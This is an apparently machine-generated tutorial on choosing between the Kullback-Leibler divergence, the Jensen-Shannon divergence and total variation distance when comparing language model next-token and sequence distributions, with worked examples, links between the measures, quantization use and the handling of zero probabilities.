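# Choosing divergence measures for comparing language model output distributions

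## Output distributions and the three measures

A language model computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Two models will usually give different probabilities, and so will one model before and after further training. A divergence measure is a formula that reduces this difference to a single number. Researchers who compare language models mostly use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence or the total variation (TV) distance. All three take two lists of probabilities as input, but they return numbers on different scales. A reported "divergence of 0.15" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and, for KL and JS, the base of the logarithm.

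### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of one, a punctuation mark or a single character. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can use, often a hundred thousand or more. Given a text, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

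p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 1.946, 0.693 and 0, their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Two models can therefore have quite different logits and identical output probabilities, which is a good reason to compare probabilities rather than logits.

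A language model's output is a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next in the given text. Companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface (API) report these probabilities, if they report them, as natural logarithms. A probability of 0.70 becomes a log-probability, or logprob, of −0.357, and 0.10 becomes −2.303. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and all lower probabilities have negative logprobs.

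To generate a text, a program draws a token from the model's next-token distribution, appends it, and has the model compute a new distribution for the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define a language model as a distribution over all finite texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the next-token probabilities along it, including that of the end token. If three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.50 and 0.90, and the end token after them has probability 0.80, the text has probability 0.252. With logprobs the product becomes a sum, here −1.378. The probabilities of all possible texts make up the sequence distribution.

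Two common settings change the probabilities before a program draws a token. With temperature, the program divides all the logits by a number before applying the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution towards the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 flatten it. Truncated sampling sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. Top-k, top-p and min-p are different rules for choosing which tokens to drop.

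### What researchers compare

Some comparisons involve two separate models. In knowledge distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the divergence between them measures how closely the student matches the teacher. Other comparisons involve one model before and after a change. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews and measured how far the result had moved from the original. Interpretability researchers keep the model fixed and vary the prompt to measure how a particular piece of context affects the output. Occasionally the second distribution comes from a simple automaton whose probabilities researchers know exactly. Amini and colleagues note that researchers have used such comparisons to test how well neural networks learn.

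A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces a next-token distribution with 100,000 entries at every position of every text. Summarizing the difference between two such distributions as a single number lets a researcher average over a collection of prompts, rank several fine-tuned versions by their distance from the original, or set a threshold.

In *AdaSD*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2025) used the square root of the JS divergence to decide which tokens to accept in speculative decoding, a way of speeding up text generation in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a large target model accepts or rejects them. With two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as draft and target, they found on 20 sample prompts that this value was consistently higher at rejected tokens than at accepted ones, and they then based their acceptance rule on it.

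None of the three measures depends on what the tokens mean, so a shift of probability between two synonyms can produce the same value as a shift between "yes" and "no".

### The definitions

Below, p and q are two distributions over the same set, and x is a token, or a whole text when comparing sequence distributions. The QuantEcon lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* defines a statistical divergence as a function that assigns any such pair a number from zero to infinity, and assigns zero only when the two distributions are equal.

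The KL divergence is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Individual terms are negative wherever q gives x more probability than p does, but their sum never is. Terms with p(x) = 0 count as zero. The KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats. The KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that p can produce. Swapping p and q generally changes the value.

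The KL divergence also equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy, H(p,q) − H(p). The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how spread out p is. The cross-entropy, H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x), has q(x) in place of p(x) inside the logarithm.

For the JS divergence one first forms the equal mixture of the two distributions, m(x) = ½(p(x) + q(x)), and then averages the KL divergence of each from the mixture:

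JS(p,q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m) = H(m) − ½(H(p) + H(q))

The JS divergence is symmetric in p and q and has an upper bound. Since m is at least half of p and half of q at every x, the ratios p/m and q/m never exceed 2, so neither KL term can exceed ln 2. The maximum is therefore about 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit. *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances* (Nielsen, 2021) derives the JS divergence by minimising the average of KL(p||c) and KL(q||c) over all distributions c. The equal mixture m gives the minimum, which is a reason to use it as the reference point.

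The TV distance needs no logarithm:

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance is symmetric, has no unit, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The factor of one half is worth checking because some papers omit it. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (Dagan, Lee and Pereira, 2008), for example, uses the sum of absolute differences without the half, as the L₁ norm, which runs from 0 to 2.

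### A worked example

Suppose two models continue the words "Tomorrow it will be", and only three next tokens are possible. The first model gives the distribution p, and the second gives q.

| Token | p | q | m | Absolute difference | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| cloudy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
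| windy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.0851 | 0.0920 |

The TV distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.20. The last two columns give KL(p||q) ≈ 0.085 nats and KL(q||p) ≈ 0.092 nats. For the JS divergence, the same calculation against the mixture m gives KL(p||m) ≈ 0.0227 and KL(q||m) ≈ 0.0211, which average to about 0.022 nats.

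The two KL values are close here because the distributions are similar, but they can differ more for other pairs. In a QuantEcon example with two continuous distributions, one flat and one that falls to zero at one end, the KL divergence is 0.76 nats in one direction and 0.34 in the other, while the JS divergence is 0.098.

With natural logarithms, the TV distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, a bound that Dagan and colleagues give in its L₁ form. In the example, the bound is 0.206, slightly above the actual TV distance of 0.20. TV places no similar limit on KL, which can be infinite even when TV is small.

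### Metrics, square roots and logarithm bases

A mathematical distance, or metric, must meet two conditions that a divergence need not. It must be the same in both directions, and it must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from p to q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. The triangle inequality lets a researcher conclude that if model A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

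The TV distance is a metric, unlike the KL divergence, which is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In the example, where m is the mixture, KL(p||q) is 0.085, but KL(p||m) + KL(m||q) is only 0.043, which violates the triangle inequality.

The JS divergence is symmetric, but it too violates the triangle inequality, since the detour totals 0.011 and the direct route is 0.022. Its square root, often called the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies the inequality here, with the two legs of the detour adding up to 0.1485 and the direct route at 0.1480. The Jensen-Shannon distance is a metric for every choice of distributions.

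The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Jensen-Shannon distance are different quantities that are easy to confuse. SciPy's "jensenshannon" function returns the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Someone who overlooks this will report the distance as the divergence. A GitHub user pointed out the opposite error in another package, which labelled the divergence as a distance.

The base of the logarithm is another source of error. Authors often write "log" without stating the base, though Lu and colleagues say that their values lie between 0 and 1 because they use base 2. For the example pair, a "Jensen-Shannon" figure could be 0.022, 0.032, 0.148 or 0.178, depending on the base and on whether someone has taken the square root.

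| Quantity | Range | Symmetric | Metric | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, averaged under p | 0 to infinity | no | no | 0.085 nats (0.123 bits) |
| KL, averaged under q | 0 to infinity | no | no | 0.092 nats (0.133 bits) |
| JS divergence | 0 to 0.693 nats (1 bit) | yes | no | 0.022 nats (0.032 bits) |
| Square root of JS | 0 to 0.833 (1 in base 2) | yes | yes | 0.148 (0.178 in base 2) |
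| TV distance | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | 0.20 |

A paper that reports a JS value should therefore give the logarithm base and say whether the value is the divergence or its square root. If it does neither, the largest values in its results may help readers work this out. For example, a value above 0.693 cannot be a JS divergence in nats.

### Origins

The KL divergence comes from statistics. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended Shannon's definition of information to general probability spaces. For statistical purposes, they considered two populations more different the more easily the best available test could tell them apart. They used "divergence" for the sum of the two directions, KL(p||q) + KL(q||p), which Harold Jeffreys had already studied, whereas "KL divergence" now means one direction alone. The sum, 0.177 nats in the example, is symmetric, but it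 has no upper limit and also violates the triangle inequality.

Jianhua Lin named the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence in 1991. "Shannon" refers to entropy and "Jensen" to Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that the entropy of a mixture is never below the average entropy of its parts. Nielsen points out that Robin Sibson's "information radius" of 1969 already included the divergence as a special case. In *A new metric for probability distributions*, Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a bounded metric that equals the square root of the JS divergence up to a constant factor.

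By then, the JS divergence was already in use in language processing. Dagan and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in the late 1990s, believed they were the first to use it in the field. They estimated the probability of word pairs that never occur in a training corpus by using data on similar words. Two words counted as similar if they tended to occur with the same words, that is, if the divergence between their distributions was small. They tried KL, JS and the L₁ norm, among other measures. One advantage of JS was that it needed no special treatment of zero counts. On unseen verb-object pairs, the JS version made significantly fewer errors than an earlier similarity-based method.

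## What each number means, and why direction matters for KL

In the weather example, the TV distance was 0.20, the KL divergence 0.085 nats and the JS divergence 0.022 nats. These values cannot be compared with one another because TV measures how easily an observer can tell the models apart, KL measures how much worse predictions get when one model is mistaken for the other, and JS measures how much information a single output gives about which model produced it.

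### TV: the best guess from one sample

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose one of the two models, draws one token from it, and asks an observer who knows both distributions to name the model. The observer does best by naming whichever model gives the token the higher probability, which is the first model for "sunny" and the second for "cloudy" or "windy". This strategy is right 70% of the time when the token comes from the first model and 50% of the time when it comes from the second, or 60% overall.

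The best possible success rate is (1 + TV)/2, which ranges from 50% for identical distributions to 100% for distributions that do not overlap. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that TV therefore limits how well any detector can tell two APIs apart using one output.

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. The probability of "sunny" differs by 0.20 between the two models, that of "sunny or windy" differs by 0.10, and no set of tokens differs by more than 0.20. The average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the output also differs by at most 0.20. These limits apply only to the outputs that the two distributions describe. A TV of 0.01 between next-token distributions does not limit the TV between whole texts to 0.01, because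 differences can build up from token to token.

Price and colleagues also interpret TV in terms of paired outputs. You can pair outputs from two models, without changing either model's distribution, so that the two outputs are identical with probability 1 − TV. If TV is 0.01, 99 pairs in 100 can match exactly.

TV depends only on how much probability moves. Taking 0.01 from a token that had 0.50 counts the same as taking 0.01 from a token that had 0.01, even though the second token's probability falls to zero. KL is very different in these two cases.

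### KL: extra code length and evidence

A compression program saves space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a distribution q uses −log₂ q(x) bits for token x. If the weather tokens come from p, a code designed for p needs 1.157 bits per token on average, and a code designed for q needs 1.280. The difference, 0.123 bits, is KL(p||q). Akopyan, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds Between the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Minmax Divergence*, describe KL divergence as the efficiency lost by encoding under a faulty assumption.

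KL(p||q) is also the average evidence per token for the first model over the second when the first model produces the tokens. The token "sunny" gives ln(0.70/0.50), or 0.336 nats, of evidence for the first model. "Cloudy" gives −0.405 and "windy" −0.693, which count in favour of the second model. Weighted by the first model's probabilities, these values average 0.085 nats.

Evidence from independent draws adds up. An observer who starts undecided and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about 4.6 nats of evidence (ln 100). The expected evidence reaches that level after about 54 draws from the same prompt if the first model is the source, and after about 50 if the second is, since the expected evidence per draw is then KL(q||p). Any single run may take more or fewer.

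### JS: what a sample reveals about its source

In the coin-flip game, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about which model is the source. Seeing "sunny" raises the probability of the first model from 0.50 to 0.58, while "cloudy" lowers it to 0.40 and "windy" to 0.33. On average, one token removes 0.032 bits of the uncertainty, and this average is the JS divergence. QuantEcon explains that JS is the mutual information between the source and the sample. When JS is at its maximum of 1 bit, a single token is enough to identify the source.

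JS also has a coding interpretation. Suppose tokens arrive from both models equally often, and the receiver has to use a single code because it does not know which model produced each token. The best choice is a code for the mixture m, whose average code length exceeds that of separate codes for the two models by the JS divergence. Using a code for some other distribution c adds exactly KL(m||c) to the average length (Briët and Harremoës, 2008, *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*).

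The JS divergence uses equal odds by convention. Akopyan and colleagues proved that no other odds make a sample more than about 6% more informative than equal odds do. Very unequal odds can make it much less informative, because the observer is already nearly sure which distribution it came from.

The Chernoff entropy measures how fast an observer's error rate falls when they can take many samples, and it is lower than both KL values. When QuantEcon compared fourteen pairs of distributions, the JS divergence and the Chernoff entropy ranked them in the same order, but each direction of KL ranked them differently.

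### Inequalities that link the measures

Knowing one of the three values limits what the others can be:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)  (Pinsker)

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))  (Bretagnolle-Huber)

TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV · ln 2

KL and JS are in nats here. The first inequality, Pinsker's, is the bound on TV from the previous section. According to *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit up to a KL of 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber gives the tighter one above that. At 2 nats, Pinsker's limit reaches 1, the largest value TV can take, while Bretagnolle-Huber gives 0.93. Both inequalities hold for either direction of KL, so a researcher who has both values can use the smaller KL.

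The inequalities between TV and JS come from Briët and Harremoës, who use a version of TV that runs from 0 to 2. JS reaches its upper limit when the two distributions agree exactly on the tokens they share and put the rest of their probability on different tokens. It comes close to its lower limit when the difference consists of many small shifts among likely tokens, as in the weather example. TV there is 0.20, so JS must lie between 0.020 and 0.139, and its actual value is 0.022.

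| TV | JS is at least | JS is at most | KL is at least | KL is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | no limit |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.020 | no limit |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.347 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.624 | 1.66 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.686 | 3.92 | no limit |

The last column matters most in practice. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) notes that TV alone gives no general upper bound on KL. Such a bound requires further information, such as a known minimum for the probabilities.

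### Small and large differences

If a model moves a tenth of the way from p to q in the weather example, its probabilities become 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The TV distance from p falls tenfold, from 0.20 to 0.02. KL falls much further, from 0.085 to 0.0010 nats, as does JS, from 0.022 to 0.00025. TV is proportional to the size of the change, while KL and JS are roughly proportional to its square.

Sason gives the general rule that, for small changes, KL is close to half the chi-square divergence, the sum of (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x), and JS is close to one eighth of that divergence. So when two distributions are close, KL is about four times JS and the direction of KL hardly matters. In the weather example, the ratio of KL to JS is already 3.9 in one direction and 4.2 in the other. The approximation requires every probability to change by a small proportion of itself, but a rare token's probability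 can change by a large proportion even when TV is tiny.

When two distributions are close, KL and JS scale with the square of the differences in probability. If a new compression method reduces KL by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01 nats, the typical change in probability has only halved. The square roots of KL and JS scale linearly with small differences, as TV does.

Very small KL values are also hard to compute accurately, because the program adds positive and negative terms that are far larger than their sum. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. In ordinary cases with 32-bit numbers, more than 85% of the results from PyTorch's standard formulas were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. With 16-bit numbers, similar errors appeared near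 10⁻³, a value that occurs in real comparisons. Although a true KL can never be negative, about three in ten results were negative at still smaller divergences.

Programmers often replace negative KL values with zero, which hides the obvious errors but leaves the wrong positive values in place. Using 64-bit arithmetic removed the errors introduced by the function that compares two lists of probabilities, but not the rounding already present in its inputs. Yang and colleagues therefore compute KL directly from the logits.

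At the other extreme, when two distributions differ greatly, TV and JS approach their maximum values. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.99, TV is 0.98, JS is 0.637 nats and KL is 4.5 nats. If both models become more certain, giving their more likely token 0.9999 instead of 0.99, TV rises only to 0.9998 and JS to 0.692, while KL roughly doubles to 9.2. TV and JS may therefore give nearly the same value to several models that all differ greatly from a reference. KL still separates them, but mostly by how small their smallest relevant probabilities are, which may not matter to the researcher.

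### The same two changes in opposite order

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Change A moves 0.10 from the first token to the second, giving 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. Change B lowers the third token's probability to one in a billion and adds the difference to the first token's, which rises to almost 0.51.

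| Measure | Change A | Change B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.10 | 0.01 | A |
| JS | 0.0051 | 0.0035 | A |
| KL(original‖changed) | 0.021 | 0.151 | B |
| KL(changed‖original) | 0.020 | 0.010 | A |

Change A is ten times as large as change B by TV, but only about a seventh as large by KL(original||changed). The reversal comes from the rare token, which change B makes ten million times less likely. The natural logarithm of ten million is 16.1, and the original model produces this token once in a hundred draws, so the token adds 0.161 to the average, more than change B's total KL(original||changed).

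The right ranking depends on the use. Someone who reads a few outputs will notice change A sooner. But if the rare token begins a warning or a refusal, change B has practically removed that behaviour, even though its TV cannot exceed 0.01.

KL(changed||original) gives the same ranking as TV and JS in this case. The changed model almost never produces the rare token, so the token adds almost nothing to an average over that model's outputs. Swapping the arguments reverses the ranking.

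### What the first argument of KL does

KL(p||q) is an average under p, so the first argument determines how much each token counts. A token adds a great deal if it is likely under p and very unlikely under q, but very little if it is very unlikely under p, even if q gives it most of its probability. Papers that treat one distribution as the reference usually call KL(reference||candidate) the forward KL and KL(candidate||reference) the reverse KL. These names swap if the other distribution is the reference, so writing out the formula is safer.

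Suppose a reference model is given "The coin landed on" and assigns probability 0.49 to "heads", 0.49 to "tails" and 0.02 to everything else, which we treat as a single outcome for simplicity. A narrow candidate distribution assigns 0.97 to "heads", 0.01 to "tails" and 0.02 to the rest, so it has one peak where the reference has two. A wide candidate assigns 0.30 to each word and 0.40 to the rest.

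| Measure | Narrow candidate | Wide candidate | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(reference‖candidate) | 1.57 | 0.42 | wide |
| KL(candidate‖reference) | 0.62 | 0.90 | narrow |
| TV | 0.48 | 0.38 | wide |
| JS | 0.189 | 0.128 | wide |

The reference produces "tails" about half the time, and each time the log ratio is ln(0.49/0.01), or 3.9. "Heads" partly offsets this, because the narrow candidate gives it more probability than the reference does, and the total is 1.57 nats. In the other direction, the narrow candidate produces "heads" 97% of the time. The reference also gives "heads" a high probability, so the log ratio for each of these tokens is only ln(0.97/0.49), or 0.68. The narrow candidate almost never produces "tails", so the mismatch there has little effect on the total.

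If the narrow candidate's probability for "tails" drops to 0.00001 and the lost probability goes to "heads", KL(reference||candidate) rises from 1.57 to 4.95. It would be infinite if the probability of "tails" were zero. KL(candidate||reference) only rises from 0.62 to 0.68. The wide candidate has the opposite fault, because 40% of its outputs are continuations that the reference hardly ever produces. KL(candidate||reference) weighs these heavily. KL(reference||candidate) is therefore the better measure of what a candidate has lost, and KL(candidate||reference) is the better measure of what it has added.

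The first argument also determines which model a researcher needs to sample from, if sampling is needed. With both models' full next-token distributions for a prompt, the researcher can calculate the divergence directly by summing over every token. Otherwise, estimating KL(p||q) requires tokens or texts generated by p and the probability that each model gives them.

A KL estimate from samples can be too low when most of the divergence comes from a rare token. In change B, a batch of 20 tokens from the original model has an 82% chance of not containing the rare token. The average log ratio in a batch without it is zero or slightly negative, although the true KL is 0.151.

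PyTorch's kl_div function takes its arguments in the opposite order from the written formula. To get KL(p||q), a programmer has to pass the log-probabilities of q first, then the probabilities of p.

### A natural reference: measuring quantization damage

Some comparisons have an obvious first argument. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The copy should behave like the original, so the original is the reference, and KL(original||copy) measures how badly the copy predicts what the original would have written. The asymmetry is useful here because this direction gives the most weight to tokens that the original would often have chosen but the copy makes unlikely, and losing those tokens makes the copy worse for its users.

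The usual alternative is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative logprob per token on a test text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (Kong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows that on text that follows the original model's distribution, the copy's perplexity is the original's multiplied by exp(KL(original||copy)). A KL of 0.05 nats therefore raises perplexity by 5.1%.

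On text written by people, the relation no longer holds exactly, because the copy may predict some passages better than the original did. Those gains can offset losses on other passages and leave the perplexity unchanged, whereas any change in the copy's probabilities makes KL greater than zero.

KL also appears to separate methods more sharply. *ApexQuant* (2026) compared several ways of reducing models to 4 bits and found that their perplexities spanned 8%, while their KL values spanned a factor of 3.5. Part of this contrast arises because KL starts from zero for an undamaged copy, whereas perplexity starts from the uncertainty that the original model already had. The formula above gives perplexities about 8% apart for copies with KL values of 0.03 and 0.105 nats, which differ by a factor of 3.5.

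An average KL can still hide where the damage is. For models that generate protein sequences, *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compared the KL at each position with the entropy of the original model's distribution there, which is low when the original is confident. Quantization affected ProtGPT2 mostly where the original was uncertain, so small numerical errors could change which of several plausible continuations was most likely. In ProteinGLM, it took probability away from the original's preferred tokens where the original was most confident. The second pattern is more worrying because it overrides clear preferences.

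The choice of direction can seem to matter a great deal in quantization experiments. Kong and colleagues quantized one layer of a model at a time to 8 bits, ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose, and tested whether KL gave the same ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over six models, tau was 0.79 for one direction of KL and −0.13 for the other.

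This result is hard to interpret. Kong and colleagues call the successful direction "student to teacher", where the student is the quantized copy, and say it penalizes probability that the copy assigns to tokens that are unlikely under the original. That description fits KL(copy||original), but their proof and practical recommendation concern KL(original||copy).

The gap is also surprisingly large. Reducing one layer to 8 bits is usually a small change, and the two directions should nearly agree when changes are small. Rounding errors or swapped arguments in the software could produce such a gap, and are worth ruling out before concluding that one direction is better. Yang and colleagues found that numerical errors altered KL-based rankings of layers in a quantized language model.

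### Two peers, and the usual remedies

When a researcher compares two companies' models, or one model's answers to two different prompts, neither side is the reference. The direction of KL is then arbitrary, but it still affects the result if a paper reports only one direction. In the coin example, the KL between the reference and the narrow candidate is either 1.57 or 0.62, depending on the direction.

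The simplest remedy is to report both directions. A large gap between the two values shows that one model covers outputs the other almost never produces. But the two directions can give opposite rankings, as they do in the coin example and for changes A and B, so the researcher still has to decide which kind of difference matters. Estimating both values also takes samples from both models.

Adding the KL divergences in both directions gives the symmetric quantity that Jeffreys studied, but the larger term can dominate it. For change A the sum is 0.041, with about half coming from each direction. For change B it is 0.161, of which 0.151 comes from one direction. The sum therefore ranks B as the larger change, as KL(original||changed) does alone, and a reader who sees only the sum can't tell which model gives little probability to outputs the other favors. The sum is also infinite whenever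 either direction is.

JS is a reasonable default for comparing two peers because it needs no reference and is always finite, since it limits how much any token can contribute. A token to which one model gives 0.01 and the other almost nothing adds at most half of 0.01 times ln 2, or about 0.0035 nats. In change B, JS is about 0.0035 whether the rare token drops to one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, while KL(original||changed) rises from 0.059 to 0.151. This insensitivity may be welcome for ordinary text, because tiny probabilities are often poorly estimated and seldom affect what a user sees, but it is a drawback when searching for rare but serious behaviour. JS also doesn't show which model dropped the token, so a study that relies on it should list the tokens or prompts that contribute most, with the probabilities from each model.

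## When one model gives a token zero probability

In change B above, a rare token's probability fell to one in a billion, and KL(original||changed) was 0.151 nats. If the probability had fallen to exactly zero, the KL would have been infinite, while TV and JS would have stayed almost the same. Exact zeros are common, and researchers who need a finite KL have to alter either the probabilities or the formula.

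### Where the zeros come from

In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token zero probability, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. A token whose logit is 50 below the highest still has about 2 × 10⁻²² times the top token's probability. Two models with the same vocabulary therefore have a finite KL divergence in both directions, as long as nobody alters their outputs.

Developers often alter a model's output probabilities. Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens. A program that must produce valid computer code can block every token that would break the syntax by setting its logit to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero. Price and colleagues point out that even censoring swear words makes KL infinite.

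Rounding can also produce zeros. In half precision, a common 16-bit number format, any positive number below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero. If the top token has a probability near 1, any token whose logit is more than about 17 lower gets a probability of zero. With 32-bit numbers, the gap has to exceed about 104. Storing log-probabilities instead of probabilities avoids the problem, since both formats can easily represent a number like −50.

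Other zeros come from estimating probabilities by counting responses. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers with those of survey respondents from particular demographic groups. In one of their methods, a model wrote 30 answers in a row, and the share of each answer served as its probability. An answer with a true probability of 0.05 is absent from 30 independent draws 21% of the time. In another method, the model wrote the percentages itself and could write 0%. The survey data also have a zero for any answer that no respondent picked.

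A zero count rarely means something is impossible. Dagan and colleagues cite IBM researchers who examined almost 366 million words of English and concluded that 14.7% of the word triples in any new text would be missing from that collection. When an API returns only a short list of tokens, the probability of a token missing from the list is unknown rather than zero.

### Why only KL becomes infinite

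Meister and colleagues give an example with three answer choices. Suppose p is the distribution of survey respondents and q is the model's.

| Answer | p | q | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) | Part of TV | Part of JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.047 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.018 |

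The infinite term in KL(p||q) is 0.05 × ln(0.05/q(C)). It grows by 0.115 each time q(C) becomes ten times smaller, without limit. Answer C adds nothing to KL(q||p), because that divergence is an average under q and q never produces C.

JS compares each distribution with the average of the two, so C adds only ½ × 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.017 nats. The TV distance is 0.05, because the model has moved 0.05 of probability from C to B.

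### The added constant sets the result

The usual way to get a finite KL is to replace the zero with a small number. For the example, KL(p||q) then depends mostly on which number the researcher picks:

| Zero replaced by | KL(p‖q) in nats |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.49 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.72 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.95 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.19 |

Rescaling q so that it adds up to 1 again changes these values by at most 0.001. TV stays within 0.001 of 0.05 throughout.

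The constant can also decide which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. Its probabilities for the two main answers are far off, and its TV from p is 0.45, but it has no zeros and its KL is 0.54 nats. Measured by KL, the first model is closer to the respondents when the constant is 10⁻⁶, but the second is closer when it is 10⁻¹⁰.

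Published studies differ widely in what they add. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) adds 10⁻⁸ to every probability in both distributions, rescales them, and computes KL in bits. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares models' stated and revealed preferences, adds 0.001 to the denominators only and uses base-10 logarithms. For the three-answer example, the first procedure gives 1.05 and the second 0.064. The constant accounts for about a factor of five, and the logarithm base for the rest. Adding a constant only to the denominators also makes the KL of two identical distributions slightly negative.

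Other researchers avoided the constant by choosing another measure. Meister and colleagues scored their models by average TV, partly because KL becomes infinite when an answer has zero probability. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used a measure based on JS to test whether models give the same answer when a question is rephrased. They compared the models with people, who give one answer rather than a probability for each. A person's distribution is therefore 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rest, so KL would be infinite for anyone who changed their answer.

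### What each remedy measures

With a floor, KL measures how badly q predicts p, assuming q gives every token at least the chosen probability. That is reasonable when something justifies the floor, such as the sample size. If q comes from 30 answers split 18, 12 and 0, adding one imaginary answer to each count gives a KL of 0.008 nats, and adding half an answer gives 0.026. The amount added still changes the result, but neither value depends on an arbitrary power of ten. Price and colleagues object that such added counts require choosing a setting and that no general guarantee limits the error.

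Mixing q with a uniform distribution means replacing it with, say, a mixture of 99% q and 1% uniform. KL then measures how well q would predict p if, on average, one in a hundred of its tokens were replaced with a token chosen uniformly at random. An early work, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, describes the equivalent method of adding a constant to every probability and rescaling the result.

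The effect of smoothing depends heavily on vocabulary size. Mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution gives a KL of 0.09 nats if the three answers are the only options, but 0.62 nats if they are three tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, because each token then gets only 10⁻⁷ from the uniform distribution. Adding even 10⁻⁶ to each of 100,000 tokens and rescaling moves 9% of the total probability.

The skew divergence mixes q with p instead. Lee's *Measures of Distributional Similarity* defines it, in the notation used here, as KL(p || αq + (1 − α)p) and uses α = 0.99, so p is compared with a mixture of 99% q and 1% p. The mixture gives nonzero probability to every token that p can produce, and the divergence can't exceed ln(1/(1 − α)), or 4.6 nats for α = 0.99, whatever the size of the vocabulary. In the example it is 0.18 nats. The result still depends on α, and is 0.07 nats for α = 0.9 and 0.30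 nats for α = 0.999.

Lee wanted to keep KL's asymmetry because "fruit" may be the best substitute for "apple", while "apple" is a poor substitute for "fruit". On a task that used similar words to predict unseen verb-object pairs, the skew divergence had an average error rate 4% lower than JS. Lee suggested that sparser data may require a lower α but did not test this.

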